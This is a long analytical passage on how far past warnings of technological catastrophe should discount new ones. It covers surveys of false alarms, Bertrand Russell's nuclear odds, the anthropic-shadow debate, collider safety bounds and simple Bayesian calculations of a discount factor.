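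The long delay is some evidence for Smalley's claim that assemblers are impossible, but its strength depends on how hard people tried to build one. Suppose there was an even chance that someone would have built one by now if assemblers are possible. Their absence then favours Smalley by two to one. If hardly anyone tried, that chance was much lower and the ratio is close to one to one. The missed dates are a better reason to distrust the next forecast of when assemblers will arrive than to think assemblers would be safe.

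## Surveys of many past warnings

We can't learn from six famous cases how often warnings turn out to be right. That requires collecting many warnings and scoring them all by the same rules. A few researchers have done this, mostly for health and environmental hazards, where scientists have had decades to check the claims.

### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

In 2001 the European Environment Agency published a volume of case studies about early warnings that nobody had acted on. Its editors also invited industry representatives to submit cases in which precaution had turned out to be unnecessary, but no suitable examples emerged.

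Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, searched more widely. They searched the literature for terms such as "health scares" and "over-regulation", interviewed experts from industry, universities, campaign groups and think tanks, and found 88 cases that somebody had called needless. They then checked each one against current science, starting with reviews by bodies such as the World Health Organization. *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), a fuller account that Hansen and Tickner published for the Agency, lists all 88 cases with a verdict on each.

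Only four cases counted as "regulatory false positives". A case counted if authorities had suspected a risk and taken measures to reduce it, and later evidence gave "high confidence", meaning at least 67 percent, that the activity did not pose that risk.

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Radon gas in houses |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones and brain cancer |
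| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | Coffee and pancreatic cancer |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power, where they left out radioactive waste |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in bacon, which can form carcinogens but prevent botulism |
| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

American regulators required warning labels on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, through a mechanism that seems irrelevant in people. They also delayed food irradiation for years before reviews found irradiated food safe. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra corn because it expected a fungal disease to ruin much of the harvest, but the disease returned in a milder form.

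The fourth case was a false alarm based partly on counts of past events. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill with a flu virus resembling the one that had killed tens of millions in 1918, and one of them died. Epidemics in 1946, 1957 and 1968 suggested an eleven-year cycle, and another theory was that dangerous strains return after 60 or 70 years. The government set out to vaccinate the whole population and reached 40 million people. The epidemic never came, but the vaccine was linked to a rare nerve disease, Guillain-Barré syndrome, which struck about one in 100,000 to 200,000 of those vaccinated and fewer than one in a million of the rest. Counts are usually better evidence than argument alone, but three evenly spaced epidemics were far too few to establish a cycle.

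### What the definition leaves out

Only four of the 88 cases, less than 5 percent, were false positives, and Hansen and colleagues concluded that fear of false positives is not a reasonable argument against precaution. But the figure is low in large part because of how they defined a false positive.

The study excluded alarms that led to no regulation, such as the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. That makes sense in a study of regulation, but any study of warnings should count the vaccine claim as a false alarm, because large studies found no such link and the claim frightened many British parents out of vaccinating their children. If all 11 excluded alarms were false, the number of false alarms would rise from 4 to 15.

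The 32 disputed cases matter even more, because Hansen and colleagues did not count an alarm as false while scientists still disagreed about it. Showing that something is harmless is very hard. Hansen and Tickner mention that the International Agency for Research on Cancer had placed only one substance in its category for things that are probably not carcinogenic to humans. If every disputed alarm also proved false, the total would be 47 of the 88 cases, or 53 percent. The share of false alarms could therefore be anywhere from 5 percent to more than half.

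The verdicts also largely leave out the scale of the harm. Acid rain counts as a real risk because an American government programme found that it had damaged some sensitive forests, especially high-altitude spruce, even though the programme also found that most forests were not known to be affected. A warning of damage to a few mountainsides would get the same score as a warning of dying forests everywhere. This is tolerable for food additives but not for predictions of catastrophe, which are mainly claims about scale.

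Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, called Hansen and colleagues' project an excellent idea but objected to how it identified real risks. He argued that they labelled many highly uncertain risks as real when nobody had demonstrated harm. He said they sometimes treated regulators' deliberately high estimates as true values, or statistical associations as proven causes, and in one case relied on an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow. Cox thought these criteria might explain why they found so few false positives.

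Cox is right that a regulator's worst-case assumption is evidence of what the regulator feared, not of what happened. His criticism makes the figure of four unreliable, but it doesn't make the critics' original lists reliable. The 28 real risks include the industrial chemicals PCBs, the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, and the thinning of the ozone layer, which a 1994 book had dismissed. Even if Cox were right about half of the 28, the critics would still have listed 14 real dangers as false alarms.

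The 88 cases came from people who were looking for false alarms, so they are not a sample of all warnings. The American Council on Science and Health's *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times* supplied all or part of the case against 28 of them. Hansen and Tickner accepted two of those 28 as false positives and judged six to be real risks. Their study is therefore better evidence of how far to trust lists of false alarms than of how often warnings are false.

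For the same reason, it can't support Hansen and Tickner's further claim that false positives are "few and far between" compared with ignored dangers. The Agency also picked its ignored dangers by hand. Later writers have also oversimplified the result. Garnett and Parsons (2017), in *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle*, report that all but four of the cases were real risks or still undecided. This overlooks the 24 cases in the other three categories.

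Most of the 88 alarms were about foods, medicines, pesticides and consumer products. Scientists could usually feed the substance to rats or compare people who had used it with people who had not. The study is therefore only partly relevant to warnings based on argument alone.

### A list made before the answers were known

A smaller study avoids much of the selection problem. Allan Mazur of Syracuse University scored 31 controversies over technology and health from 1948 to 1971, according to *True Warnings and False Alarms*, a review of his book in Resources. He took them from a 1977 book by Edward Lawless, who couldn't have chosen them to fit what scientists learned later. Mazur judged 18 of the warnings valid and 13 not valid.

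In Mazur's survey, 58 percent of the warnings were valid, although with only 31 cases the underlying share could easily be anywhere from about 40 to 75 percent. Warnings from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution were right more often than those from a government official or a campaign group. The amount of news coverage made no difference. A reader can't dismiss a warning just because journalists exaggerated it, as they did after Asilomar.

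Even here, the verdicts depend on who makes them. In their table, Hansen and Tickner attribute to Mazur all or part of the case against seven of the 88 alarms, including the one about mercury in fish. They accepted none of the seven as a regulatory false positive, and they classed mercury in fish as a real risk.

Mazur's result is the closest thing to an estimate of how often past warnings were right, and it is much less favourable to sceptics than the claim that such warnings always fail. But Lawless collected public controversies, which may not be typical of warnings in general. A product that harms some of its users is also very different from a technology that destroys civilisation, and few of the cases can have involved a threat on that scale.

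### The parade of failed prophecies

There are essays about warnings on that larger scale, but no scored surveys. One of the best essays, by Ben Landau-Taylor in *Palladium* (April 2026), describes a century of popular predictions that technology was about to end civilisation. After the First World War, people expected bombing and poison gas to do it. After the Second World War, they feared nuclear explosions, then worldwide fallout, and in the 1980s "nuclear winter", in which soot from burning cities would block the sun and cause famine. Paul Ehrlich predicted mass starvation in the 1970s, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972) described collapse as pollution grew and raw materials ran out. Fears of global warming followed, and then fears of AI.

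Landau-Taylor thinks the public gives each predicted apocalypse 20 or 30 years to arrive and then loses interest, usually without anyone having refuted it. He looked for examples from before the First World War and found almost none. In the nineteenth century some intellectuals worried that Britain and other industrial countries would run out of coal, but the public took little notice. If he is right, people have been predicting technological doom for only about a century, starting just after industrial weapons had killed millions in the war.

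The essay is strongest where Landau-Taylor compares a prediction with what happened. The Second World War, which tested Baldwin's fears about bombing, killed about 7 percent of Europe's population, roughly the same share as the Thirty Years' War. Landau-Taylor estimates that new weapons such as tanks and aircraft caused less than a tenth of the deaths in the Second World War. Ehrlich also gave a date for the famines he predicted, and they had not happened by then. Food, metals and fossil fuels are more abundant now than when people predicted they would run out.

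Predictions of nuclear winter have been only partly tested. Smoke from burning oil wells in the 1991 Gulf War did not rise as high as predicted. Smoke from Canadian wildfires in 2017 reached the stratosphere but cleared faster than the models implied. This is useful evidence against the models, but nobody has observed the effects of a hundred cities burning at once.

The failures are also not independent, so there are effectively fewer of them than there seem to be. Three are versions of the fear of nuclear war. Landau-Taylor notes that Ehrlich, after being wrong about famine, became a leading organiser of the nuclear winter campaign. Two mistakes by overlapping groups with similar habits of thought are weaker evidence than two mistakes by unconnected people.

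*The Limits to Growth* may not belong among the failed warnings. In 2013 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of AI, published a review of historical attempts to plan decades ahead. Its researcher Jonah Sinick began with the common impression that the book's long-term predictions had mostly failed, but he changed his mind after reading it. The book's central claim was that society would probably collapse by 2100 if resource use kept growing exponentially. Sinick found that both critics and defenders had seriously misrepresented the book.

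MIRI had an interest in finding that old warnings were better than their reputation, but it had committed in advance to publishing the whole correspondence with Sinick, and some of his verdicts were unfavorable. He thought the mathematician Norbert Wiener had been naive to fear that automation would soon cause a crisis far worse than the Great Depression. The chemist Svante Arrhenius was harder to classify as right or wrong. More than a century ago he worked out how carbon dioxide warms the Earth, but he greatly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels and expected the warming to do good.

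### Bertrand Russell's odds

Russell's forecast is easier to score than most because he gave numbers and dates. Lists of failed predictions tend to leave out that he gave several different ones.

At a rally in February 1958, Bertrand Russell gave humanity an even chance of existing 40 years later and said that the hydrogen bomb had to be banned if mankind was to survive, according to a news report reprinted in International Socialist Review (1958). In August 1959 he complained that someone had misquoted him as saying that extinction by the end of the century was likely, when he had said that the chances "were even", according to BRACERS (2017), a catalogue of his letters. In October 1961 he told a crowd in Trafalgar Square that they would be lucky if any of them were alive in a year.

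A few months after the Cuban missile crisis, an interviewer reminded Russell of this in Playboy's *Bertrand Russell* (1963). Russell replied that everyone had been lucky. He then gave the three-to-one odds against survival that Bailey cites, "speaking as a mathematician", but showed no calculation.

If the risk is the same every year, an even chance over 40 years means just under 2 percent a year, and odds of three to one against surviving from 1963 to 2000 mean almost 4 percent. Taken literally, the Trafalgar Square remark implies at least 50 percent in a single year. Russell can't have believed that in 1961 and the 4 percent figure in 1963 unless the missile crisis had greatly reassured him, and he said it had not. The 1961 figure was probably rhetoric. Anyone scoring old predictions has to decide whether to count such remarks, and someone looking for a striking failure will choose the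 most extreme one.

Russell's odds also combined two claims, that there would be a nuclear war and that it would kill everyone. In the same interview, he estimated that a war would kill at least half the people of America and Russia and everyone in Britain and Western Europe, which would be a disaster but not extinction. The absence of a war by 2000 counts against the high chance he gave to one, but it isn't evidence of how many people a war would have killed.

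### Warnings that people ignored

Scott Alexander's list of neglected dangers on Astral Codex Ten includes tobacco, leaded petrol, the opioid painkiller OxyContin, al-Qaeda and the tensions that led to the First World War.

A list of past warnings makes warnings look less reliable than they are if it leaves out correct ones that had no effect. The European Environment Agency's case studies from 2001 are all of this kind. Leaving out dangers that nobody noticed doesn't change the share of warnings that were right.

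Leaded petrol is a good example of an ignored harm, but not of a warning based on argument rather than data. The geochemist Clair Patterson campaigned against it, but AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, points out that he was trying to stop an existing problem from getting worse. Partly for this reason, the group gave his case only 3.74 out of 10 for foresight in a review of historical precautions.

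Even notorious false alarms can be half right. In the October 2025 essay *the doomers were right*, algon33 observes that machines did put textile workers out of work and that books did reduce people's ability to recite long poems from memory. Society was not ruined as predicted, and the benefits were large. As with acid rain, such a warning counts as correct if judged by the mechanism it described, but not if judged by the scale of harm it predicted.

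### Why remembered cases mislead

Alexander was replying to an argument about coffee. People once feared that coffee would cause trouble, it turned out to be fine, and so AI will be fine too. He compared this to arguing that, because somebody once wrongly denied that halibut are fish, AI must also be a fish. (He added that kings had feared coffee houses as breeding grounds for revolution, and that revolutionaries did in fact organise in them.)

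Alexander's more serious point was that an example is weak evidence if someone went looking for it. He used the war in Ukraine to illustrate this. A report that Russia has good tanks is almost worthless if the speaker was searching for Russian advantages, because even the weaker army will be better at something. It would be slight evidence if the speaker had picked one aspect of the war at random. Alexander admitted that his own side makes the same mistake. For example, the AI researcher Stuart Russell likes to recall that Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how one could happen. The story shows that a distinguished expert can be wrong about what is impossible, but nobody doubted that.

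Pessimists Archive, which collects newspaper clippings about past alarms over inventions such as bicycles, elevators and radio, has the same weakness. Because it is a collection of panics, it can't show what share of all warnings were panics. The investor Marc Andreessen nevertheless cited it in an essay on AI and wrote that its history "makes the pattern vividly clear".

Warnings that proved right can also be remembered more often than those that proved wrong. Carl Shulman, who had helped draw up a list of historical predictions for Sinick's project, wrote in a July 2013 comment on *Can we know what to do about AI?* (JonahS, 2013) that many of the cases "are known because of their prescience or impact". He concluded that the ratio of successes to failures on the list was almost meaningless. Sinick thought that conclusion was too strong.

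A made-up example suggests that Shulman was nearer the truth. Suppose 100 people issue warnings and 10 are right. If historians remember all 10 successes but only one in ten failures, the record will contain 10 successes and 9 failures, and warnings will seem right more than half the time. If journalists instead remember all 90 failures and only one success, warnings will seem right about 1 percent of the time. Nobody knows how strong either effect is, so we can learn very little from the ratio in a remembered list about how often warnings are right.

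### Twenty cases in half an hour each

AI Impacts had to rely on remembered cases too. For its 2020 review it searched the internet, asked friends and colleagues, and offered a bounty for leads. It wanted to know whether anyone had ever dealt successfully with a severe, novel problem decades ahead, without much chance to learn along the way. It investigated 20 leads and scored them from 0 to 10 on seven criteria, then took a weighted average:

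- how many years ahead people acted (weight 20);
- how little feedback they had while developing a solution (10);
- how complex a prediction the solution required (5);
- how novel the threat was (3);
- how severe it was, how specific the solution was to it, and how little support they had from other scientists (2 each).

These criteria don't include whether the warning was correct, so the scores can't show how often warnings are right. Szilard, who had kept his patent on the chain reaction secret to stop the Nazis from using it, served as a benchmark and scored highest, at 7.24. Alexander Fleming's 1945 warning that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria was next, at 7.11. The year 2000 problem scored 5.76 and Asilomar 5.70. Ehrlich's *The Population Bomb* scored higher than both, at 5.99, although its predictions failed.

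The scores are also very rough. One researcher spent about half an hour on each case, and on average his high estimate for a score was 80 percent above his low one. More than half of the cases might have outscored Szilard on a closer look, so the gap between the scores for Y2K and Asilomar is not meaningful. In earlier work for MIRI, Sinick had looked at Szilard's secrecy and thought it a poor example of foresight, because it was obvious that a huge source of energy could become a weapon and that the Nazis should not have it.

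Feedback was usually available in the cases surveyed. The average score for lack of feedback was 3.8, where 10 would mean no feedback at all, and no case scored above 7. People preparing for Hurricane Katrina could learn from earlier hurricanes. When the Swiss planned a mountain fortress, they could see which weapons had worked in other countries' wars. Feedback was also available for most of the six warnings examined earlier, because scientists and engineers could test nitrogen, bacteria, chlorine and computer clocks without waiting for a disaster.

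AI Impacts offered two interpretations. Feedback may be common everywhere, in which case people preparing for advanced AI should expect some too, or AI may be unusual in providing so little. The review doesn't show which is right. Its method may also have favoured cases with feedback, because people eventually learn who was right in those cases, which makes them easier to find.

### What an unbiased list would need

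The most important requirement for a survey is to choose the warnings before looking at the outcomes. Researchers who study forecasting already do this, and *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) describes several examples. In one, 13 of 18 predictions proved correct. In another, a reviewer scored technology forecasts that experts had made in 1967 for the year 2000, and found about 80 percent correct for computers and communications but fewer than half in other fields. These forecasts were about what people would build rather than what harm it would do, but the same procedure would work for warnings.

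A researcher could collect every warning of large-scale harm from technology that appeared in, say, three newspapers, two scientific journals and the records of one parliament between 1945 and 1990. Each entry would record the mechanism, the predicted scale, any deadline or probability, and any condition, such as Russell's demand for a ban on the bomb. The list would separate forecasts from safety questions and group warnings that share an author or a model. It would also include harms that the same newspapers and journals failed to anticipate, so that readers could compare false alarms with missed harms.

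Scoring would take the most work. At least two people should judge each case separately and publish their disagreements, since Mazur differed so much from Hansen's team. They would need one category for undecided cases and another for dangers that people averted. Half an hour per case would not be enough, because Sinick had to read a whole book to discover that its reputation was wrong.

The forum post *please someone make a dataset of supposed cases of tech* calls for a list of this kind and suggests a budget of up to $20,000. Its author had asked several people who work on AI safety whether one existed and had found none. The list would record whether the people giving each warning were also building the technology, and whether their claims could have withstood scrutiny at the time. Both are good questions. The physicists who asked about igniting the air were building the bomb, for example,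 while the best-known critics of the colliders came from outside particle physics.

Nobody appears to have published such a dataset as of late 2026. Even a perfect one could not include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to record it.

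## What human survival can and cannot show

These missing entries would distort the record even if every warning of extinction had been sound. If scientists on each of 100 planets correctly calculated that a new machine had a 50 percent chance of killing everyone there, and people switched it on anyway, the people on about 50 planets would survive. Historians on each of those planets could truthfully report that no extinction followed the only warning of one. This selection effect is worse than people's tendency to remember some warnings and forget others, because no amount of searching can correct it.

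Landau-Taylor opens his Palladium essay with a list of predicted catastrophes, then remarks that "civilization has not been destroyed". The forum post *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* replies to such arguments that living people could never have observed anything else. It adds that, for all we know, "doomsday preachers may be great at their job". This reply comes from research on natural disasters, where the problem is stated mathematically.

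### How survivors could underestimate a danger

The astronomer Ćirković (2007), in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, considered an eruption like Toba's in Sumatra about 74,000 years ago, which by one speculative account left only about 1,000 people alive. He set the probability of such an eruption in a given period, P, at 0.5, and the probability that humanity survives it, Q, at 0.1.

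Picture 2,000 copies of the Earth. On 1,000 of them there is no eruption. The other 1,000 have one, and people survive on 100. That leaves 1,100 inhabited Earths, of which 100, or one in eleven, have an eruption in their past. If the survivors take this share as the true rate, they will infer about 9 percent when the real figure is 50 percent, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. In general:

Rate among survivors = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

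Factor by which this is too low = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

The factor depends heavily on how deadly the eruption is. With P at 0.5, the formulas give these results:

| Chance of surviving an eruption (Q) | Survivors with an eruption in their past | Too low by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 1.06 |
| 50% | 33% | 1.5 |
| 10% | 9% | 5.5 |
| 1% | 1% | 50.5 |
| 0% | None | No limit |

Ćirković concluded from the last row that the past is no guide to events that nobody could survive. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued that scientists therefore systematically underestimate how often such catastrophes happen. They used "anthropic shadow" to mean the histories that nobody could be alive to observe. *A Pin and a Balloon* extends the idea to human activity. If luck has hidden the true danger, a natural catastrophe may be long overdue, and a surprisingly small human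 action might set it off.

### Why survival is still evidence

Critics accept these formulas but deny that survivors should multiply their estimates by 5.5. *Against Anthropic Shadow* (Crisford 2022) describes a game of Russian roulette with two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and live. For a second round, you can keep the same gun or switch. Players who keep the same gun have about a 50 percent chance of surviving both rounds. Players who switch have about one chance in 1,000, because they are certain to use the dangerous gun once. If surviving the first round were no evidence about which gun you had picked, you would have no reason to prefer keeping it to switching. Survival must therefore be strong evidence that you picked the safer gun, even though you could not have lived to observe the opposite result.

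The philosopher Thomas (2024) explains in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* that the correction goes wrong because it treats the rate of catastrophes as known. Ćirković's formula uses that rate to calculate the record survivors should expect to find, but survivors already have the record and need to estimate the rate from it.

Suppose the geological record covers eleven periods and contains one eruption, which people had a one in ten chance of surviving. The true rate per period might be 1/11, the simple count, or 1/2, the corrected estimate.

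| | If the rate is 1/2 | If the rate is 1/11 | Evidence favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People survive all eleven periods | 0.14% | 39% | 1/11, by about 280 to 1 |
| Given that they survive, their record contains exactly one eruption | 39% | 10% | 1/2, by about 4 to 1 |
| Both | 0.05% | 3.9% | 1/11, by about 72 to 1 |

The second row shows the effect Ćirković described. Among survivors, one eruption in eleven periods is evidence for the higher rate. But the first row is much stronger evidence in the other direction, because very few planets with a rate of 1/2 last that long. Multiplying by 5.5 uses the second row and ignores the first. Thomas compares this to reading a medical test without considering how common the disease is. He shows that over a long record the two effects cancel and the simple count is about right.

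When an event has been counted zero times, its true rate is probably somewhat higher than zero, even if the event has no bearing on anyone's existence. For example, a coin that lands tails 1,000 times in a row probably has some small chance of landing heads.

Thomas also explains why the shadow seems so convincing, even though our survival so far is evidence about the rate of catastrophes. A record without extinctions resembles a catch from a net with six-inch holes, which tells you nothing about small fish because the net can only catch large ones. The comparison fails because our survival depended on the rate of catastrophes, while the holes would have been the same size whatever was in the pond.

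### The assumption in dispute

The two sides disagree about whether people may count their own existence as evidence. Defenders of the shadow take their existence as given and ask only what else the record shows. Thomas treats it as evidence, like any other fact. He imagines Jack on Earth and Jill on Mars, where eruptions on Earth can't hurt her. Jill can treat the long survival of people on Earth as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. If she and Jack share everything they know about Earth's history, they differ only in that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill. Thomas sees no reason why that should affect anyone's estimate of volcanic risk.

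Thomas's argument also assumes that if you know a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, you should be 50 percent confident of heads, even when the result affects how many people will exist. Some theories about how to reason from one's own existence reject this assumption, and Thomas acknowledges that it is controversial.

The two best-known theories nevertheless lead to his conclusion in simple cases. Under one, you reason as if you were a random member of your world's population. The other also treats worlds with more people as more likely to be yours. Taylor (2023), in *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, applies both to the Cold War. Suppose a 99 percent risk of extinction and a 10 percent risk were equally likely beforehand. The chance of surviving was 1 percent in the first case and 90 percent in the second, so under either theory, survival makes the lower risk 90 times as likely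 as the higher one.

The best reply appeals to other planets. If there are enough inhabited worlds, somebody will reach our stage of history however common catastrophes are, so we can't infer the rate from the existence of people at this stage. Crisford found that this argument supports the anthropic shadow, but only if you reason as if you were a random member of a very narrow group, the observers who have reached the same point in their planet's history as us. It is unclear what "the same point" would mean for aliens, since it could be 4.5 billion years after their planet formed or 100,000 years after they began to speak.

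The effect nearly disappears with a broader group. In a forum discussion of Thomas's paper, started by Rose (2024) in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Lukas Finnveden worked through a case with two planets where the risk per period was equally likely to be 50 percent or 10 percent. After one period of survival, the probability of the higher risk fell to 38.5 percent under one theory and 35.7 percent under the other, so survival was evidence of safety under both. Another participant, Will Howard, argued that people who had survived many rounds of a deadly game would be too confident about the next one. He withdrew the objection after writing a simulation in which ordinary updating gave the best strategy.

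Thomas is probably right. If so, failed warnings of extinction do count against the people who made them, as humanity's survival to 2000 counts against Russell's odds. The forum post is therefore too generous to doomsday preachers.

### The date at which the Earth formed

The safety of particle colliders can be defended without settling this dispute. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) worried that earlier writers had relied on the Earth's survival as evidence. They pointed out that catastrophes might sterilise a typical region of space every 10,000 years, and we might have been extremely lucky. So they looked for evidence that did not depend on that luck.

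For black holes and strangelets, evidence can come from objects whose destruction would not have killed us. None of the planets from Mercury to Neptune has collapsed in 4.6 billion years, and astronomers can see many stars more than 10 billion years old. One possible loophole is that a collapsing planet might throw out particles that then destroy the Earth, but the distant planets and stars largely close it.

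This doesn't work for vacuum decay, the change in empty space that Hut and Rees considered. Because it would spread at the speed of light, nobody could see it coming or observe a place it had already destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom instead used the Earth's rather late formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang.

If vacuum decay were common, a few civilisations would still exist by luck, but nearly all of them would be on planets that formed early. If the average time between catastrophes in a region is τ, the probability that the region is still intact after time t is e^(−t/τ). With a τ of one billion years, a region that was intact 5 billion years after the Big Bang would have only a 1.7 percent chance of lasting until the Earth formed. Tegmark and Bostrom multiplied an estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each date by this survival probability to find when a typical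 observer's planet should have formed. They did not need to know how long intelligent life takes to evolve, because that time reduces the number of survivors by the same proportion whenever the planet formed.

Earth is unlikely to have formed as late as it did if τ, the average time between such catastrophes, is short. The probability is 5 percent if τ is 2.5 billion years, and 0.1 percent if τ is 1.1 billion. Tegmark and Bostrom therefore concluded, with 99.9 percent confidence, that such catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. According to the Brookhaven review, nature causes the relevant collisions at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators do. The risk from accelerators is therefore at most 10⁻¹² per year.

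Tegmark and Bostrom called this "reassuringly small", though it is still 1,000 times higher than the strict standard Kent derived from British policy on radioactive waste. Thomas thinks their indirect method was unnecessary because, if survival counts as evidence, the fact that our region has lasted 13.7 billion years gives a stronger result. It rules out a τ below about 4.5 billion years with 95 percent confidence, while their method rules out only values below 2.5 billion.

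Either way, the bound covers only catastrophes that nature could also cause and that would permanently sterilise a planet. Tegmark and Bostrom said that it does not cover nuclear war, engineered microbes or nanotechnology. Earth's survival under cosmic rays, for example, is not evidence that self-replicating machines are safe, because cosmic rays do not create them.

The same limit applies to *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019), which covers only natural risks. Our species has lasted about 200,000 years. That is a million times more likely if the annual risk of extinction is one in 100 million than if it is one in 14,000. But humanity would have a more than 99 percent chance of surviving 80 years with a technology that carried an annual extinction risk of one in 14,000. For new technologies, the short record is a bigger problem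 than any anthropic shadow.

### Which of the six warnings are affected

Most historical warnings concerned harms that many people would have survived, so we can see whether they came true. This applies even to many predictions about the end of civilisation. According to Palladium, the populations of Tokyo, Hiroshima and Nagasaki exceeded their pre-war levels about a decade after the Second World War. If the war had gone as badly as Baldwin feared, survivors could still have confirmed that he was right.

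Only three of the six warnings described something that might have left no witnesses:

| Warning | Could people have survived to record the harm? | Evidence that does not depend on human survival |
|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere | No | Measured rates of nitrogen fusion |
| Black holes and strangelets | No | White dwarfs, other planets and old stars |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes, in nearly every version | Tests on volunteers and mice |
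| Ozone depletion | Yes | Measurements of ozone and chlorine |
| Year 2000 problem | Yes | Reports of computer failures |
| Self-replicating nanomachines | Not in the worst version | None that is decisive, since nobody has built them |

For the first two, the selection effect hardly matters, because the case for safety never had to depend on our survival. Atmospheric ignition is also a good test of whether the effect makes survival worthless as evidence. If it did, we would have learned nothing from the 50-megaton Soviet explosion of 1961 about whether such a bomb can ignite the atmosphere, which is hard to believe.

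### Near misses and smaller disasters

Even someone who accepts the anthropic shadow can learn from events that nearly caused a catastrophe, since people usually survive them. *Datasets that change the odds you exist* (Dynomight, 2024) uses the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 as an example. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance each year of an equally severe crisis, and each crisis has a 25 percent chance of becoming a nuclear war. The annual risk of war is then 1 percent. At that rate, the chance of 62 years without nuclear war is about 54 percent, so getting through those years is only weak evidence that the risk is zero rather than 1 percent.

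Counting crises is more informative, and selection distorts the count only slightly, even on the pessimistic assumption that any nuclear war would kill everyone. If the true crisis rate (P) is 4 percent and the chance of surviving a crisis (Q) is 75 percent, Ćirković's formula gives survivors a crisis rate of 3 percent, which is too low by a factor of only 1.3. The 25 percent chance that a crisis leads to war is the weakest part of this estimate. President Kennedy gave a similar figure, but it was a personal judgement, and no count of crises can show how close each one came to war.

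Smaller versions of a disaster are useful for the same reason. A nuclear war would probably leave survivors who rebuilt, so if cold wars usually ended in nuclear war, most people living after a cold war would find traces of one. Taylor credits this point to Michael Vassar. We find no such traces, and the shadow can't explain their absence, because people could have survived to see them. A commenter on "Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses" observed that scientists know of few natural events, if any, that nearly wiped out humanity. If asteroids and volcanoes were much more dangerous than they seem, we should find more close calls in the record.

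This reasoning requires the small event and the large one to have the same cause, so that the frequency of one helps estimate the frequency of the other. Asteroids meet that condition, since large and small ones hit the Earth in the same way. Grey goo doesn't yet have a smaller version to count, because even the DNA robots made in New York can't spread on their own.

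## How large a discount the record supports

Most past warnings concerned harms that people would have survived to record, so we can count the warnings that failed and ask how far they should lower a new estimate. No survey of catastrophe warnings has recorded the probabilities people gave, so the numerical examples here only illustrate the reasoning and don't measure how often warnings come true.

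### Counting failures

Suppose the warnings are independent and each has the same unknown chance, p, of coming true. The chance that none of n warnings comes true is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper limit on p is the value at which this chance equals 5 percent.

| Warnings, none of which came true | 95 percent upper limit on p | Average p, starting from a uniform prior |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 39% | 12.5% |
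| 20 | 14% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 3% | 1% |

After six false alarms in a row, we still can't rule out with 95% confidence that more than a third of such warnings are right. When all n warnings in a long record were false alarms, the upper limit on the share that are right is about 3/n.

The last column gives a best single guess for p instead of a limit. It uses a uniform prior, which treats every value of p from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely beforehand. If k warnings out of n came true, the average value of p is then (k + 1)/(n + 2). For six warnings, this estimate is 1/8, or 12.5 percent, if none came true, and it doubles to 2/8, or 25 percent, if one did.

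A sceptic could object that a uniform prior starts from an average of 50 percent, which is very generous to people who predict doom. Starting from 10 percent is like having already seen eight more false alarms. The estimate is then about 6 percent if none of the six warnings was correct, and 12.5 percent if one was. Both figures are half what the uniform prior gives, but one correct warning still doubles the estimate.

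Nobody has tested the warning about nanomachines, so the record covers five of the six warnings examined earlier, and not all five failed. Ozone depletion did occur, and the year 2000 warning counts as a success if it was about wrong dates but not if it was about economic collapse. With a uniform prior, the estimated chance that a similar warning proves right is 14 percent after no successes in five, 29 percent after one and 43 percent after two.

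### Scoring the stated probabilities

A simple count ignores how confident each forecaster was. It is fairer to ask how surprising the outcome was, given what people said.

If forecasters put the chance of harm at 10 percent in each of six unrelated warnings, the chance of no harm in any of the six cases was 0.9⁶, or 53 percent. If they put it at 50 percent each time, the chance of no harm was 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent. A forecaster who said 1 percent each time would have given that outcome a 94 percent chance. Seeing no harm in all six cases therefore favors the 1 percent forecasts over the 10 percent forecasts by a likelihood ratio of only 1.8, but over the 50 percent forecasts by about 60.

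Confident forecasters can also put fewer failed warnings down to chance. If someone always says 50 percent and that probability is right, the chance of five failures in a row is already below 5 percent. For someone who always says 10 percent, it takes 29 failures in a row to get below 5 percent.

### Estimating a discount factor

Suppose we have ten unrelated warnings, each with a stated 10 percent chance of harm. The right discount factor is either 1, which means the warnings were well calibrated, or 0.1, which means the true chance was 1 percent each time. We start by giving the two factors equal weight, so the mean factor is 0.55.

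If none of the ten came true, the calculation has three steps:

1. The chance of ten failures is 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349 if the factor is 1, and 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 if it is 0.1.
2. The weight on a factor of 1 is therefore 0.349/(0.349 + 0.904) = 0.278, which leaves 0.722 for a factor of 0.1.
3. The mean factor is 0.278 × 1 + 0.722 × 0.1, or about 0.35.

If exactly one of the ten warnings came true, the chances in the first step become 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ = 0.387 and 10 × 0.01 × 0.99⁹ = 0.091. The weight on a factor of 1 rises to 0.809, and the mean factor to about 0.83. We should then read the next 10 percent warning as 8.3 percent, compared with 3.5 percent after ten failures.

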